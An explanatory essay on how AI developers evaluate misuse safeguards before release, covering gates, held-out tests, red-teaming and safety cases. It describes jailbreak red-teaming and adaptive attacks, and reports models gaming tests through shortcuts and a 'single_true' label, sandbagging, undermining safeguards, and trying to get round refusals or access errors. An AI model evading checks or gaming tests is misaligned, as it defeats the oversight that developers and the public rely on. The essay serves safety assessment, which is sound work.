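# How AI developers test safeguards before release, and how those tests differ from research evaluations

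## Safeguards, thresholds and gates

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test each one before release for abilities that could do great damage, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Some recent models may have such abilities, and the companies have released them with safeguards, which are measures to stop those abilities from causing harm. For instance, the developer may train the model to refuse certain requests or run a second program that blocks dangerous answers. Such a release is acceptable only if the safeguards work, and the developer has to show this by testing them.

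Until about 2025, developers had little need to show that their safeguards worked. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on abilities that could lead to severe harm, that its models had so far been too limited to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. It expected that to change soon. To argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer only has to measure the model. If the argument relies on safeguards, the developer must also show that they hold up against people trying to get past them, and will continue to for as long as the model is available.

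### Kinds of safeguard

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step method for evaluating safeguards against misuse, which are technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. The institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, divides these measures into system, access and maintenance safeguards.

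System safeguards are meant to stop an attacker who can already use the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Refusal training is one example. Another is the classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers around Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. They are language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only material on biological weapons. Anthropic defined which uses were prohibited, clearly harmless or in between, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them.

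Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using a system at all. Examples include identity checks and tiers of access that give trusted users more of a model's abilities. Anthropic's version doesn't quite fit this description, because anyone can sign up for the ordinary, filtered Claude. The company instead restricts access to the version with some of the filtering lifted, which certain customers need for legitimate work in biology. Before granting an exemption, Anthropic checks that the organisation is genuine, has basic security in place and has followed the usage policy in the past.

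Maintenance safeguards keep the other measures working. Attackers find new jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model to ignore its restrictions, so an adequate classifier can become inadequate within months. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who report a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a range of dangerous questions. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When one turns up, a language model can generate many variants of the attack, and Anthropic retrains the classifier on them. The company expects that it can often make such adjustments in one to ten days. Most of this work happens after release, but Anthropic counted its ability to make quick repairs among its reasons for releasing the model.

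The institute's scheme does not cover security against theft, although a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without a classifier. It also addresses only misuse by people, whereas developers increasingly want protection against what a model might do unprompted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, covers both kinds of threat. It also includes measures that remove the dangerous ability itself, such as filtering the training data, but the forum acknowledges that someone can restore the missing knowledge by training the model further or pasting the information into the prompt.

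### What it means to rely on a safeguard

A "deployed" safeguard can mean merely one that is switched on. A stronger meaning matters for judging a release, namely that the developer relies on the safeguard and would not consider the release acceptable without it.

Anthropic's releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 show the difference. The company had trained its earlier models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. But it had judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was comfortably below the capability level at which its policy called for stronger protection, so the release did not depend on those refusals withstanding a determined attack. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level. It therefore activated a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3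 (ASL-3), and the classifiers became part of the reason the release was acceptable.

A developer may rely on a safeguard for quite a narrow purpose. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the announcement that accompanied the release, explained that the new measures were meant to stop long, end-to-end assistance with a weapons project. They were not meant to stop a user from extracting one commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin, or to defend against jailbreaks that work only on isolated questions. A screenshot of Claude giving a forbidden answer is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard has failed at its intended purpose. Whether Anthropic chose the right purpose is a separate question, and the company admitted that its protection was weaker against threats that need only a little help from a model.

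### The two-stage assessment

Most developers' policies follow the same sequence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes it as a capability assessment followed by a mitigation assessment ("mitigation" is the forum's word for a safeguard).

In the capability assessment, the developer tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires safeguards. OpenAI has two levels for each kind of danger it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model is at the "High" level if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is at the "Critical" level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole production process for a biological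 threat with no human involved. Google also has a warning line below its thresholds. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed that line for cyberattacks, and that Google sped up its work on safeguards in response, before the model had reached the threshold itself.

Tests at this stage give a clear yes or no less often than the definitions suggest, and a developer may apply safeguards because it cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model was over the threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some test tasks related to weapons, and some of the outside experts who tested it reported that it behaved differently in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic observed that it takes longer to determine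 whether a model has crossed a threshold when the model is close to it. It therefore applied the stricter protections as a precaution and kept the option of removing them later. OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity and had tightened its controls while the evaluation continued.

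Policies also differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that some developers treat a threshold as a tripwire, with an outcome such as "do not release", and say little about safeguards. It places Meta's 2025 policy in this group. Anthropic and OpenAI instead require more demanding protections at each higher threshold. The two-stage sequence fits this approach much better than the tripwire approach.

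The mitigation assessment starts once a model has, or may have, crossed a threshold. The developer puts safeguards in place, tests them, and judges whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains despite them, is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards individually and together. Testing one safeguard, such as a classifier, can locate its weakness, and testing the whole system can reveal gaps between components that each work properly on their own. Whether the residual risk is acceptable also depends on circumstances outside the model, such as who will have access to it and what an attacker could do without it, so the same test results might support one release and not another.

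This second judgement is harder to check from outside. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, describes developers depending more and more on safeguards without an agreed way to tell whether they are effective or how they compare between companies. But an error in the capability assessment may do more damage. If testers fail to draw out what a model can really do, the model appears to be below the threshold, and a strict two-stage policy then doesn't require anyone to assess its safeguards.

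### The five parts of a gate

Developers need gates because an assessment alone does not block anything. A gate is a rule that blocks a particular step until specified evidence meets a specified standard and a named person or body approves. The rule also sets what happens if either condition is not met.

OpenAI's 2025 rule for models at the High level in biology and chemistry has all five. The step is external deployment, meaning release to people outside the company. The evidence is tests of the model's abilities and an analysis of how likely severe harm would be with the safeguards in place. The standard is that the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's leaders decide, on the advice of an internal safety group. If the safeguards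 fall short, OpenAI does not release the model, and the advisers can ask for more testing or stronger protection.

The standard is usually the vaguest of these parts. "Sufficiently" doesn't specify an amount, and Anthropic's requirement that its safeguards make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model is no more exact. Anthropic acknowledged that one could read its standard more strictly than it did. It also argued that nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk of an AI-assisted weapons attack. That is a fair point, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever decides whether the safeguards meet the standard.

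The developer usually decides whether a model passes, and in most cases has also written the standard and gathered the evidence. Newman and colleagues object to this. They point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and they want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and check whether companies observe them. Their objection does not show that any particular decision was wrong, but an outsider who hears that a model "passed" has learned little without knowing what the standard was and who applied it.

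The consequence of failing a safeguard test gets too little attention. According to Ziosi and colleagues, in established risk management a developer whose safeguards prove inadequate adds more and reassesses the risk, repeating this until the risk is acceptable or the developer cancels the release. If the model is already on the market, the consequence may be a recall. If a rule requires tests but specifies no consequence for failing them, the developer can proceed despite a bad result.

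### Where gates stand

Developers place gates at four points in a model's life: before further training, before internal deployment, before public release and before wider access.

The earliest gate comes before further training, because a sufficiently capable model could do harm while still under development, for instance by breaking out of its test environment. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company means to release it. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

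Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model for practical work. At this stage, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against the model itself acting contrary to the developer's intentions before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High level for cybersecurity. As Ziosi and colleagues note, outsiders know much less about these decisions than about public releases, even though companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

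Public release is the gate most people have in mind, and the one for which developers publish the most evidence. But release usually happens in stages. A developer may start with a small group of customers, or offer the public a restricted version and give selected users fuller access. Each time access widens, the set of people who could misuse the model changes, so each stage can have its own gate. Anthropic applies a small-scale version of such a gate when it vets individual organisations that want an exemption from its classifiers.

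The same threshold can trigger gates at several of these points or at very few, depending on the capability. OpenAI lists requirements for security, external release and large-scale internal use for a model at the High level in cybersecurity. For a model at the High level in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, the only specific requirement is security controls.

### From the first frameworks to releases that depend on safeguards

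Companies adopted these rules voluntarily, beginning in 2023. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts that Anthropic led with its Responsible Scaling Policy and other leading developers followed. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. The UK government's *Emerging processes frontier AI safety*, also from 2023, already contained the essentials of a gate: set thresholds in advance, tie specific safeguards to each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards are missing. For more than a year, the hardest part of these policies stayed largely hypothetical. Then, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first use of those protections. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out multi-step research, operate a web browser and run code, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT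 Agent System Card* (2025). Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which still dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next.

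## How a research evaluation differs from a release evaluation

Much of the evidence about safeguards comes from research evaluations, which people run to learn what a model or safeguard does, without committing in advance to base a decision on the result. For example, engineers test a classifier while they build it to see which requests get through, and academics attack released models to find out how jailbreaks work. In a release evaluation, the result counts for or against a deployment under a rule that the developer set beforehand. Both kinds of evaluation can use the same prompts, so the difference is in how people use the test.

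| | Research evaluation | Release evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How does this safeguard behave, and where does it fail? | Is this safeguard good enough for this deployment? |
| Claim supported | A finding about the conditions of the test, such as "version B refuses more of these attacks than version A" | A safety claim about the system that users will get, such as "a skilled attacker needs weeks to defeat it" |
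| Protocol fixed beforehand? | Often not, because testers change it as they learn | Yes, including the standard for passing |
| Test data used in development? | Often, because the results guide the next version | No, the data and preferably the attackers are new to the safeguard |
| Who runs it | The team that builds the safeguard, or outside researchers | Preferably people outside that team |
| What follows from a bad result | Engineers learn from it and try again | The developer holds back or restricts the release until a new test gives a better result |

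The right-hand column describes what a release evaluation needs for its result to be credible. A test that a company runs just before launch may meet only some of these conditions.

### The differences in practice

The question determines what counts as success. A researcher who breaks a safeguard has learned something and may well be pleased. A developer with a launch date hopes nothing breaks, and that hope can influence many small choices, such as which attacks to include and when to stop looking for more. Several of the other conditions exist mainly to limit that influence.

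It is easy to overstate what a test shows, because one test can seem to support several claims at once. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which advises outside evaluators, separates three kinds of claim. A capability claim is about what a model can do at its best. A safeguard claim is about how well the protections hold up against a particular attack or behaviour. A comparison is about how models differ under equivalent conditions.

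Each kind of claim needs its own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control logic a model uses to work on a task. For a capability claim, OpenAI recommends the harness that draws out the model's strongest credible performance. For a comparison, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, even if a standard harness prevents some models from performing at their best. For a safeguard claim, they should mount the strongest attack the relevant adversary could credibly manage on a stated budget. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, its experts found a jailbreak that worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. They used a coding agent to build a harness that kept applying the jailbreak across turns, even after the system blocked a response. If they had tested only simpler prompts, their results would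 have supported a claim only about resistance to those prompts.

Either type of evaluation can produce any of these claims, but a developer that relies on safeguards to make a release acceptable needs a safeguard claim. A comparison can show that a new model resists attack better than the old one, but not that its resistance is sufficient. A more capable model also needs better protection than its predecessor did.

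Testers also have to make judgement calls, which are hard to make fairly after seeing the result. OpenAI reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The correction was sensible, but if a release depended on that estimate, the developer would have an interest in which successes the reviewers excluded. Setting the rule for exclusions before the test removes much of the temptation to influence that choice.

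After a bad result in research, engineers go back to work, but a bad result in a release evaluation has to restrict what the company may do. The safety group that advises OpenAI's leaders can ask for more testing, which is reasonable when the evidence is unclear. But a company that retests after every bad result may eventually pass by luck.

### The nearest existing terms

Google's vocabulary comes closest to the distinction between research and release evaluations. Its first technical report on the Gemini models separates development evaluations from assurance evaluations. The Gemini team uses development evaluations for "hill-climbing", or repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score. A group outside the model team runs assurance evaluations for governance and review, usually after an important milestone or training run, on data that the model's developers cannot use. Google recommends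 the same division to other developers, and describes development evaluations as a way to check a model's progress towards its launch criteria.

An assurance evaluation becomes a release evaluation only if a bad result can stop or change the launch. Outsiders also learn little from the label alone. In April 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had run both kinds of evaluation on Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. Google had not yet published the model card, which should have described the model's safety testing, so the public had to rely on the company's statement.

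OpenAI's framework divides dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. This division classifies dangers, so it differs from the distinction between release and research evaluations. An ability belongs in a Tracked Category if OpenAI can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three Tracked Categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these abilities for each deployment that the framework covers, using automated tests with score levels chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold.

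Research Categories contain abilities that do not yet meet all the criteria, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI is still working out how to define or measure these dangers, and it commits to studying them and developing better measurements. A finding in a Research Category can still affect a release. One of the categories is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would under real conditions. If a model sandbags, OpenAI says it will find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. Another category covers models that undermine their own safeguards. If such a model is also at the High or Critical level in a Tracked Category, the argument for its safeguards has to hold up despite that behaviour.

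### Why a reused test misleads

Suppose a developer has built twenty candidate classifiers, each of which misses 5% of harmful requests. The developer doesn't know this, so it tests each one on 200 harmful requests and picks the one with the fewest misses. A candidate will miss 10 of the 200 on average, but some will miss fewer by luck. If the candidates' errors are independent, the lowest of the twenty counts will average about 4.7 misses, or 2.4%. The developer would then report less than half the true miss rate, even without cheating. On new harmful requests, the chosen classifier would miss about 5%.

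The number of misses for one classifier follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.1. The lowest of twenty draws from that distribution is, on average, about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean.

The error becomes serious when a release depends on the number. Suppose the developer requires a miss rate of no more than 3%, or six misses out of 200. None of the twenty classifiers is that good, but there is about a 93% chance that the best scorer will appear to meet the standard on the original requests. On 200 fresh requests, the same classifier would pass only about 12% of the time. Still, fresh data don't help much if the developer can keep trying. Over five attempts, each with 200 new requests, the chance of passing at least once is about 48%. The developer therefore has to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and how to count them.

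Real candidates differ in quality, so the best scorer will usually be a better classifier than average. Candidates also tend to miss the same requests, which leaves less room for luck. A larger test helps too. With 2,000 requests for each candidate, the winner's measured miss rate would average about 4.1%. But development adds a source of bias that the example leaves out, because engineers read the failures and fix them. After a few rounds, a classifier may catch all 200 original requests and still miss many similar ones that the engineers have never seen.

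### Held-out tests and registered protocols

Held-out data are examples that developers set aside and do not use to train, adjust or choose a safeguard. The same precaution applies to tests of a model's abilities. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that testers can overestimate a model's abilities if they use the same tasks to develop their prompts and to measure the result, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart. A held-out set also becomes less useful if engineers look at the score, change the classifier and test again on the same set, because the set has then started to guide development.

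New test prompts may still be too easy if they come from the same source as the training examples. Developers often use one AI model to generate attacks on another, then train the second model to resist them. If the same attacker also writes the test prompts, a good score may show only that the second model has learned to resist that attacker's usual methods. A held-out attacker, whose attacks the developer did not use in training, provides a harder and more useful test because real attackers won't limit themselves to the methods the developer trained against.

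Determined attackers won't stop at a fixed list of prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that many published defences with low reported failure rates failed once attackers adapted to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes this result as covering twelve defences. A claim that a safeguard withstands determined attackers therefore needs to be tested by attackers who can observe the defence and change their approach, and with prompts that the developer has not seen.

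Registering a protocol means writing down how a test will work before running it. AISI calls its version preregistration. Before its testers get access to a model, they document the tasks, scoring, comparisons and the kinds of headline statement they expect to make, and draft the report. They also write guidelines for drawing out the model's abilities, but leave the final prompts and settings open because these depend on the model. AISI adopted the practice largely because developers give testers little time before a launch, and checking the method early leaves more of that time for testing. Preregistration also makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results.

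### What the figures for GPT-6 Astra support

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not specify in that announcement which prompts were in the set.

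OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail about a fixed set of jailbreak prompts covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half of those in each evaluation came from a held-out attacker. This is a good precaution because if Astra had only learned to recognise the attacks in its training, it should do noticeably worse on the held-out half.

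The comparison with older models is less informative, because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to jailbreak past GPT models. Those models were bound to do badly on prompts written to defeat them, and OpenAI acknowledges that their lower scores are expected. Selection makes the older models look worse here, whereas it made the winner look better than it was in the classifier example. If OpenAI built its cyber set in the same way, the gap between 59% and 91.5% probably overstates how much better Astra resists attacks in general.

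OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that could read its answers and change tactics over several turns. It had held these attackers out of training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. Astra again did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence that its resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks. The scoring was also closer to what matters at release, because the model succeeded only if it withstood every attempt in a given number. A refusal rate for single requests can be misleading. If an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of success each time, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the 91.5% figure does not measure how hard the model is to break.

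Both tests also measured the model without the classifiers and other protections used in the product. The complete system should therefore be harder to defeat, but these results cannot show how much harder.

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another from memory and used that one to take control of the program.

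OpenAI responded by building a new benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still achieved full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. These results make it much harder to attribute the original score to memory alone. They strengthen the case that Astra needed strict safeguards, but they are not evidence that the safeguards work. A contaminated test of ability may also do less harm at release than a contaminated test of a safeguard, because overestimating a model's danger leads developers to add more protection, while overestimating a safeguard leads them to add less.

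OpenAI wrote some of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions after training had finished. In one, a second AI model refused permission for an action, and the test recorded whether Astra tried to get round the refusal. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. In another test, the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the working environment. Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor. Because these tests were written after training, Astra could not have practised on them directly, but it may still have recognised them as tests. OpenAI also cautions that zero failures on a test does not show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

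The published figures are fairly good evidence that Astra refuses more attacks than its predecessor, including attacks from sources it did not train against, and that it is capable enough at hacking to require strong protection. They do not establish that the complete system would withstand a skilled attacker for weeks, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI did claim that the risk was acceptable when it announced that Astra's safeguards met its standard for release. It based that decision on these figures and other evidence, including attacks on the model with its safeguards in place and an internal report that it has published only in summary.

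### Objections to strict separation

The most practical objection is that there are too few expert testers to run everything twice. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to defeat a system's safeguards or draw out dangerous abilities. AISI describes this work as so labour-intensive that testers usually try each scenario only once, and AISI's most thorough assessments can take several weeks. If a developer keeps some of its best attackers away from a safeguard so that they can test the finished version with fresh eyes, those attackers can't help find weaknesses earlier.

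This adds real work, but only the final test has to be fresh. Developers can use automated attacks for most of their daily work and save part of the experts' time for the end. AISI saves effort in a similar way in its own testing, starting with quick automated tests and adding more laborious methods when the results are worrying. In the classifier example, all twenty candidates could share the first 200 requests, so a fresh final test would double the number that experts had to write, but it would reduce the chance of approving an inadequate classifier from 93% to 12%. The extra work seems well worth it when the classifier is a main reason for allowing the release.

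Developers can keep release evaluations separate from development tests and still improve safeguards by attacking them and fixing what breaks. A tester who finds a working jailbreak in a release evaluation can give it to the engineers. Hiding it to keep the test fresh would leave users in danger. Once the engineers have it, the jailbreak becomes part of the development tests, so the developer needs different attacks to find out whether the repair works more widely.

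OpenAI followed roughly this course with Astra. It searched for new attacks on the complete system and found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company introduced fixes and says it continues to test them against new and adapted attacks. It also reruns old jailbreaks to make sure they haven't started working again. Those reruns are useful, but a fix tested only against the attack that prompted it has passed only a development test. Each round of fixes and new tests takes time, which companies are often short of before a launch.

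A fixed protocol can also preserve a bad test. OpenAI used a biology test in which a model had to find the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target. The testers did not tell the model how many correct answers there were, but its transcripts showed that some versions had worked it out from a label in the test environment containing "single_true". OpenAI retired the test, partly for this reason. Testers can change a protocol as long as they record each change and the reason for it, and rerun the corrected test on any model whose earlier score they want to use for comparison.

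Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues more broadly against demanding too much rigour too soon. He points out that nuclear regulators calculate the probability of a limited set of accidents, and that drug regulators require studies of predefined effects on health. The risks from AI are broader and vaguer, and many concern future systems, for which there are no past incidents or statistics to study. He thinks mature methods could take decades to develop, which is too long either to halt AI development or to leave it without rules.

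Karnofsky therefore wants companies to adopt rough risk practices early and revise them often, as they do with their products. He suggests that critics focus less on gaps in the justification and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they list and eventually resolve open questions. OpenAI later retired the tests it used to decide whether models were at the High level for cybersecurity, because the tests had become too easy for newer models. This supports part of his argument, since a detailed standard based on those tests would already be out of date.

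But Karnofsky was writing about companies' policies, which can change often even if the test for each release is fixed. A company can rewrite its protocol after every launch, as long as it doesn't change it between the start of testing and the release decision. If it lowers the standard after seeing a bad score, the test doesn't show whether the safeguard was good enough.

His argument also depends on how much there is to measure. He expected that firm answers might be impossible until AI systems clearly posed the risks, by which time the risks might already be significant. In cybersecurity, OpenAI now says it has such a system. Its experts have watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and build working attacks from them, so a lack of real cases no longer justifies loose testing there. The argument remains stronger in biology. OpenAI's newest biology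 tests measure whether a model could help experts create novel biological threats. OpenAI found it difficult even to decide which scores should cause concern, and chose preliminary ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

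## From test results to a pass mark

A developer that has tested its safeguards fairly still has to decide which results are good enough for release. A classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests may be adequate or dangerous, depending on who is likely to attack it, how often they will try and how much damage one success would do. The AI Security Institute's five-step method helps a developer organise the evidence for this decision. In 2025, researchers from the institute and elsewhere worked out how a developer could use that evidence to estimate harm and compare the estimate with a limit.

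### One requirement through five steps

The developer first states what the safeguards have to achieve. Its usage policy may already contain a rule such as "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks". The AI Security Institute recommends turning this rule into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks. If someone then launches an attack with the model's help, the developer has failed to meet its own requirement, even though the user also broke the policy.

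The institute adds that a good requirement names the attackers and states any assumptions. "Malicious cyber attacks" could mean an amateur stealing passwords or a state shutting down a power grid, and the same test is unlikely to cover both. A developer might limit the requirement to amateurs who have little money and use the model through its ordinary interface. The developer would then need a separate requirement for professional hackers.

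Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. For the cyber requirement, it might train the model to refuse requests for working attacks, add a classifier to catch what gets through, and check customers' identities so that people it bans can't open new accounts. The list makes it easier to notice any part of the requirement that no safeguard covers. The institute accepts that the developer need not share commercially sensitive details with everyone involved.

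In the third step, the developer documents evidence that these measures work. It can run a fixed set of forbidden requests, use AI systems to generate attacks, or have a red team attack the safeguards separately and together. The institute considers it important that outsiders either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. A fixed set of requests is easy to rerun after every change, but it can't show what happens when an amateur copies a new jailbreak from a forum. A red team can test this if the developer lets its members use the same forums.

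Because safeguards can weaken after release, the fourth step is a plan for testing them again. The developer might repeat the attacks every month and whenever a new jailbreak becomes public. Finally, it judges whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that its safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. The AI Security Institute wants developers to write this justification down, show it to outside critics and publish it, with redactions if necessary. A template that accompanies the institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* lists questions for developers to work through.

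Read literally, the cyber requirement would probably rule out every current model. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that the AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although its red team needed longer than before to find a universal jailbreak. "Prevent" therefore has to mean something like "make too slow and difficult for the people we are worried about", and someone has to decide how much delay and difficulty is enough. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the related questions of which measurements developers should use and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk.

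### The argument between a test and a claim

The institute's proposed answer uses a safety case, in which a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each claim, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators and engineers have long experience with safety cases, which were formally introduced in the country's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

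*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough", the evidence is observable facts, and the arguments explain why those facts show the system meets the objectives. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so a developer can't pass merely because nobody has found a problem.

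Test reports often leave out the argument that connects the results to the conclusion. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous in cybersecurity. Feakins and colleagues object that the template goes straight from evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect them. A developer could easily make the same mistake with safeguards. Suppose a model refused 99% of test requests. That would only show that amateurs can't use it for attacks if the requests resemble what amateurs would ask, the testers are at least as skilled as amateurs, and customers get the same safeguards that the testers faced.

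Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) therefore considers a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, called the threshold T. The paper leaves the unit open, so T could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year.

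The argument rests on three claims. The first is that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along a single path, such as writing a computer virus. The second is that the safeguards, together with the developer's procedures for responding to new attacks, keep the risk on that path below T. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place. Most of the paper concerns the risk on the chosen path, but the argument also depends heavily on the first claim, which is supported by expert judgement about the results of capability tests. If the experts overlook another path, the argument may be right about the chosen path and still miss a serious risk.

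### Measuring the effort to get past safeguards

The developer in the example begins with a set of harmful requests. Experts on the threat write them to represent the help a novice would need. A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. If there are too many ways to cause harm for one set to cover, the developer could choose requests that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, such as malware tasks that look much like ordinary programming. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with harder ones.

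A red team then tries to get useful answers from the protected assistant. Its members can rephrase a request, split it into pieces or start with whichever requests look easiest. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

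This curve contains information that a refusal rate leaves out. Suppose one tester gets nothing for 39 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and fulfils 20 requests in the next hour. A second tester fulfils one request every two hours. Both have fulfilled 20 requests after 40 hours, but the first could fulfil 20 more in about an hour, while the second would need another 40.

Account bans complicate the measurement, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when the system would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their score. To set the penalty, it has a separate red team measure how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for methods that testers can't legally use, such as buying a stolen identity. If a tester spends 10 hours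 on jailbreaks and would have lost three accounts that each take 20 hours to replace, the curve shows 70 hours of effort.

The imagined developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could rush through the whole request set before the next update, whereas a novice working on a long project might need only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. This makes the testers' work harder, so it is fair only if the experts are right that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. That assumption may be reasonable for laboratory work, but a hacker using an AI agent to write and test code could probably use hundreds of answers a day.

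Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends the trend beyond the test period. The paper recommends testing continuously because this extrapolation is difficult.

### From effort to expected harm

To find out whether the extra effort is enough, the paper uses an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm releasing the protected assistant would add compared with not releasing it.

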